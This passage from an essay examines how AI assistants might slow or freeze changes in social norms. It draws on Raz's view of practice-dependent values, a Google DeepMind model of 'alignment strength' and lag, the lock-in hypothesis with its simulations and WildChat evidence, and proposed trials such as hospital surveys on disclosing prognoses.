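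| Constitution | When people draft it and the model interprets it | Repeating verdicts and, if it invites argument, never revising standards | The drafters' standards |

### How a system's answers can change the practice

A system trained in any of these ways could still make existing norms harder to change. If Raz is right, the effect may extend beyond people's opinions, because where a value depends on a practice, anything that takes part in the practice helps shape its later standards. The system could do this through the gradual, unnoticed shifts that Raz describes.

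When a friend asks for praise he hasn't earned, the practice may favour neither loyalty nor candour. If millions of people asked the same assistant what to do, and it always favoured candour, then after some years people might come to expect candour of a friend. They would have lost one good way of being friends through a product's default setting rather than through argument. This could happen without anyone making a mistake.

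With the worth of persons, which Raz exempts from his special thesis, a system could entrench only a false belief.

### The Google DeepMind model of changing norms

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model to study how people's values change when everyone has a personal assistant. It has three main variables, each a list of numbers:

- E, the values that would serve a person best in current social conditions.
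- V, the values she actually holds.
- M, her assistant's record of her values.

At each step, the assistant moves its record towards her present values:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

Her own values change for four reasons. She learns from experience, her assistant influences her, she moves towards the average of her neighbours (N), and she explores at random:

new V = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V) + s(N − V) + random change

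Here λ is the assistant's speed of learning, w is hers, and s is the strength of social influence. The paper calls α "alignment strength", though it concedes that the term is unusual. It measures how strongly the assistant draws her back towards the values it has on record. With fixed alignment, α stays the same. With adaptive alignment, it falls when her values are far from E and recovers as she catches up:

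change in α = −η × α × (E − V)² + κ(usual α − α)

The assistant can also learn faster during that time.

A small example with one value and illustrative settings shows the difference between a fixed and an adaptive assistant. A value of 0 means concealing a diagnosis, and 1 means telling the patient. A doctor and his assistant both start at 0, and conditions then change so that E becomes 1. The example leaves out neighbours and random changes, with w at 0.2 and λ at 0.1. The fixed assistant has an α of 0.5. The adaptive assistant's α also starts at 0.5, with η at 0.5, κ at 0.05 and a learning speed of 0.1 + 0.4(E − V)².

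| Step | Doctor's value, no assistant | With fixed alignment | With adaptive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

In the second step, experience moves the doctor forward by 0.16, but the fixed assistant still has his position recorded as 0 and pulls him back by 0.10. He gets nine-tenths of the way to the new norm in 11 steps without an assistant and in 78 steps with the fixed one.

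When conditions drift steadily at speed v, the user settles at a constant distance behind them:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 0.24. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, any increase in a fixed α leaves the user and assistant worse adapted. In their simulations of 1,000 users, recovery after a sudden change was much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

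The user may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when its record differs from their own values. Under steady drift that difference is v / λ, or 0.02 with the default settings, however far the record and the user's values lag behind conditions. The chance that she uses the assistant therefore stays at about 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The lag also grows if she learns about the world through the assistant. If half of what she takes to be current conditions is the assistant's record of her own values, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

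One extension of the model is closer to Raz's picture because people help to determine E. Institutions adjust to the population's average values while outside forces, such as new technology, push E forward. If institutions adjust at 0.05 per step and the other settings keep their defaults, E moves at half the speed of the outside forces when assistants exert no pull, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. The assistants slow both the norms and people's adjustment to them, which the paper calls double stagnation.

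Another extension gives every assistant a fixed constitution, represented as a point that draws all users towards it. Suppose two communities are best served by values of +1 and −1, and the constitution is at 0. If the constitution's effective pull is as strong as what people learn from experience, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even with no contact between them. This is a real drawback of central principles, but the result assumes that a constitution recommends the same values to everyone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a constitution that favours judgement over rules should cope better with change.

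The most important assumption, which concerns E, is that current conditions are the right guide to what people should value. The paper acknowledges that the model cannot distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that kept its users attached to their earlier values would benefit them. Adaptive alignment would remove that protection, because it weakens the assistant's pull on users' values whenever those values lag behind current conditions, whether the change is good or bad. It also requires measuring the distance between V and E, for which developers would need a proxy in practice. To choose one, they would have to judge which social changes people ought to keep up with, so the measurement itself would depend on a value judgement.

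### The lock-in hypothesis

A personal assistant with a long memory ties each user to her own past, whereas a system that learns from everyone could make people more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a system could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. People tell the system what they think, it learns from them, and it repeats their views back to them. Because the system seems to be an independent source, they become more confident, and the system then learns from their greater confidence.

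Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for people who are trying to estimate an unknown quantity and who also receive new evidence of their own at every step. The group locks in to a wrong answer if:

number of people × system's trust in each person × each person's trust in the system > 1

Trust here is the weight one party gives to another's stated confidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Lock-in isn't certain in a large population, because people may give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows. The result also depends on nobody noticing that the system is repeating what they told it, since a user who noticed could discount its answers.

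The researchers also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority read their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views according to how far the researchers had told them to trust it. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Opinions on all four converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions began in two opposed camps but were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds.

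This shows that the mechanism can work when agents follow instructions to trust an authority and receive no new evidence. But feedback may not explain what the agents ended up believing. The same model wrote every opinion and every summary, so the groups may have drifted towards the model's own leanings. A comparison run in which the authority could not see the agents' beliefs would help separate the two explanations.

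Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts that appeared in the conversations and used a model to pick out the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied the concepts in users' own messages were, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

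The variety of value-laden concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change smoothly. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates, though results on other measures were less consistent. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

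Qiu and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary, and they say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The data record which subjects people raised but not what they believed about them. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have found a person who can answer better. A new version might also attract a narrower range of questions because it is better at some tasks, without having taught its users anything.

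### Data that could test these models

If personal assistants mainly tie people to their own pasts, each user's views should change more slowly than those of similar people without an assistant, and differences between users should persist. If a shared system feeds everyone's opinions back to them, users' views should become more alike. Researchers could distinguish between the two models by measuring both how fast each user's views change and how much users differ from one another.

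There is already good evidence that language models can influence opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But the second result fits their equations badly, because the conversations moved people away from what they already believed, and the assistant in their basic model can only draw people back towards their recorded values. A realistic model would need to allow for assistants that argue against people's existing beliefs.

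Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials, run either by chatbot companies or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such a trial could also estimate the quantities in the DeepMind model. Researchers could give one group an assistant that remembers their opinions from a year ago, a second group an assistant that updates its record every week, and a third group an assistant with no memory of them. They would then track everyone's views on a question where norms are changing.

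Hospitals could provide a more direct test. People in many places still disagree about whether doctors should tell patients a poor prognosis, and hospitals will adopt AI medical assistants at different times. Researchers could give staff the same questionnaire every year, as Novack and colleagues reused Oken's, and compare hospitals' answers before and after adoption. This time they should also record what doctors actually tell patients, and survey the patients.

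The questionnaire should ask for reasons as well as verdicts. Suppose that doctors' opinions stayed as divided as before the assistants arrived, but fewer doctors on each side could explain the other side's reasons. A survey of verdicts alone would show no change, although the norm might have become harder to criticise.
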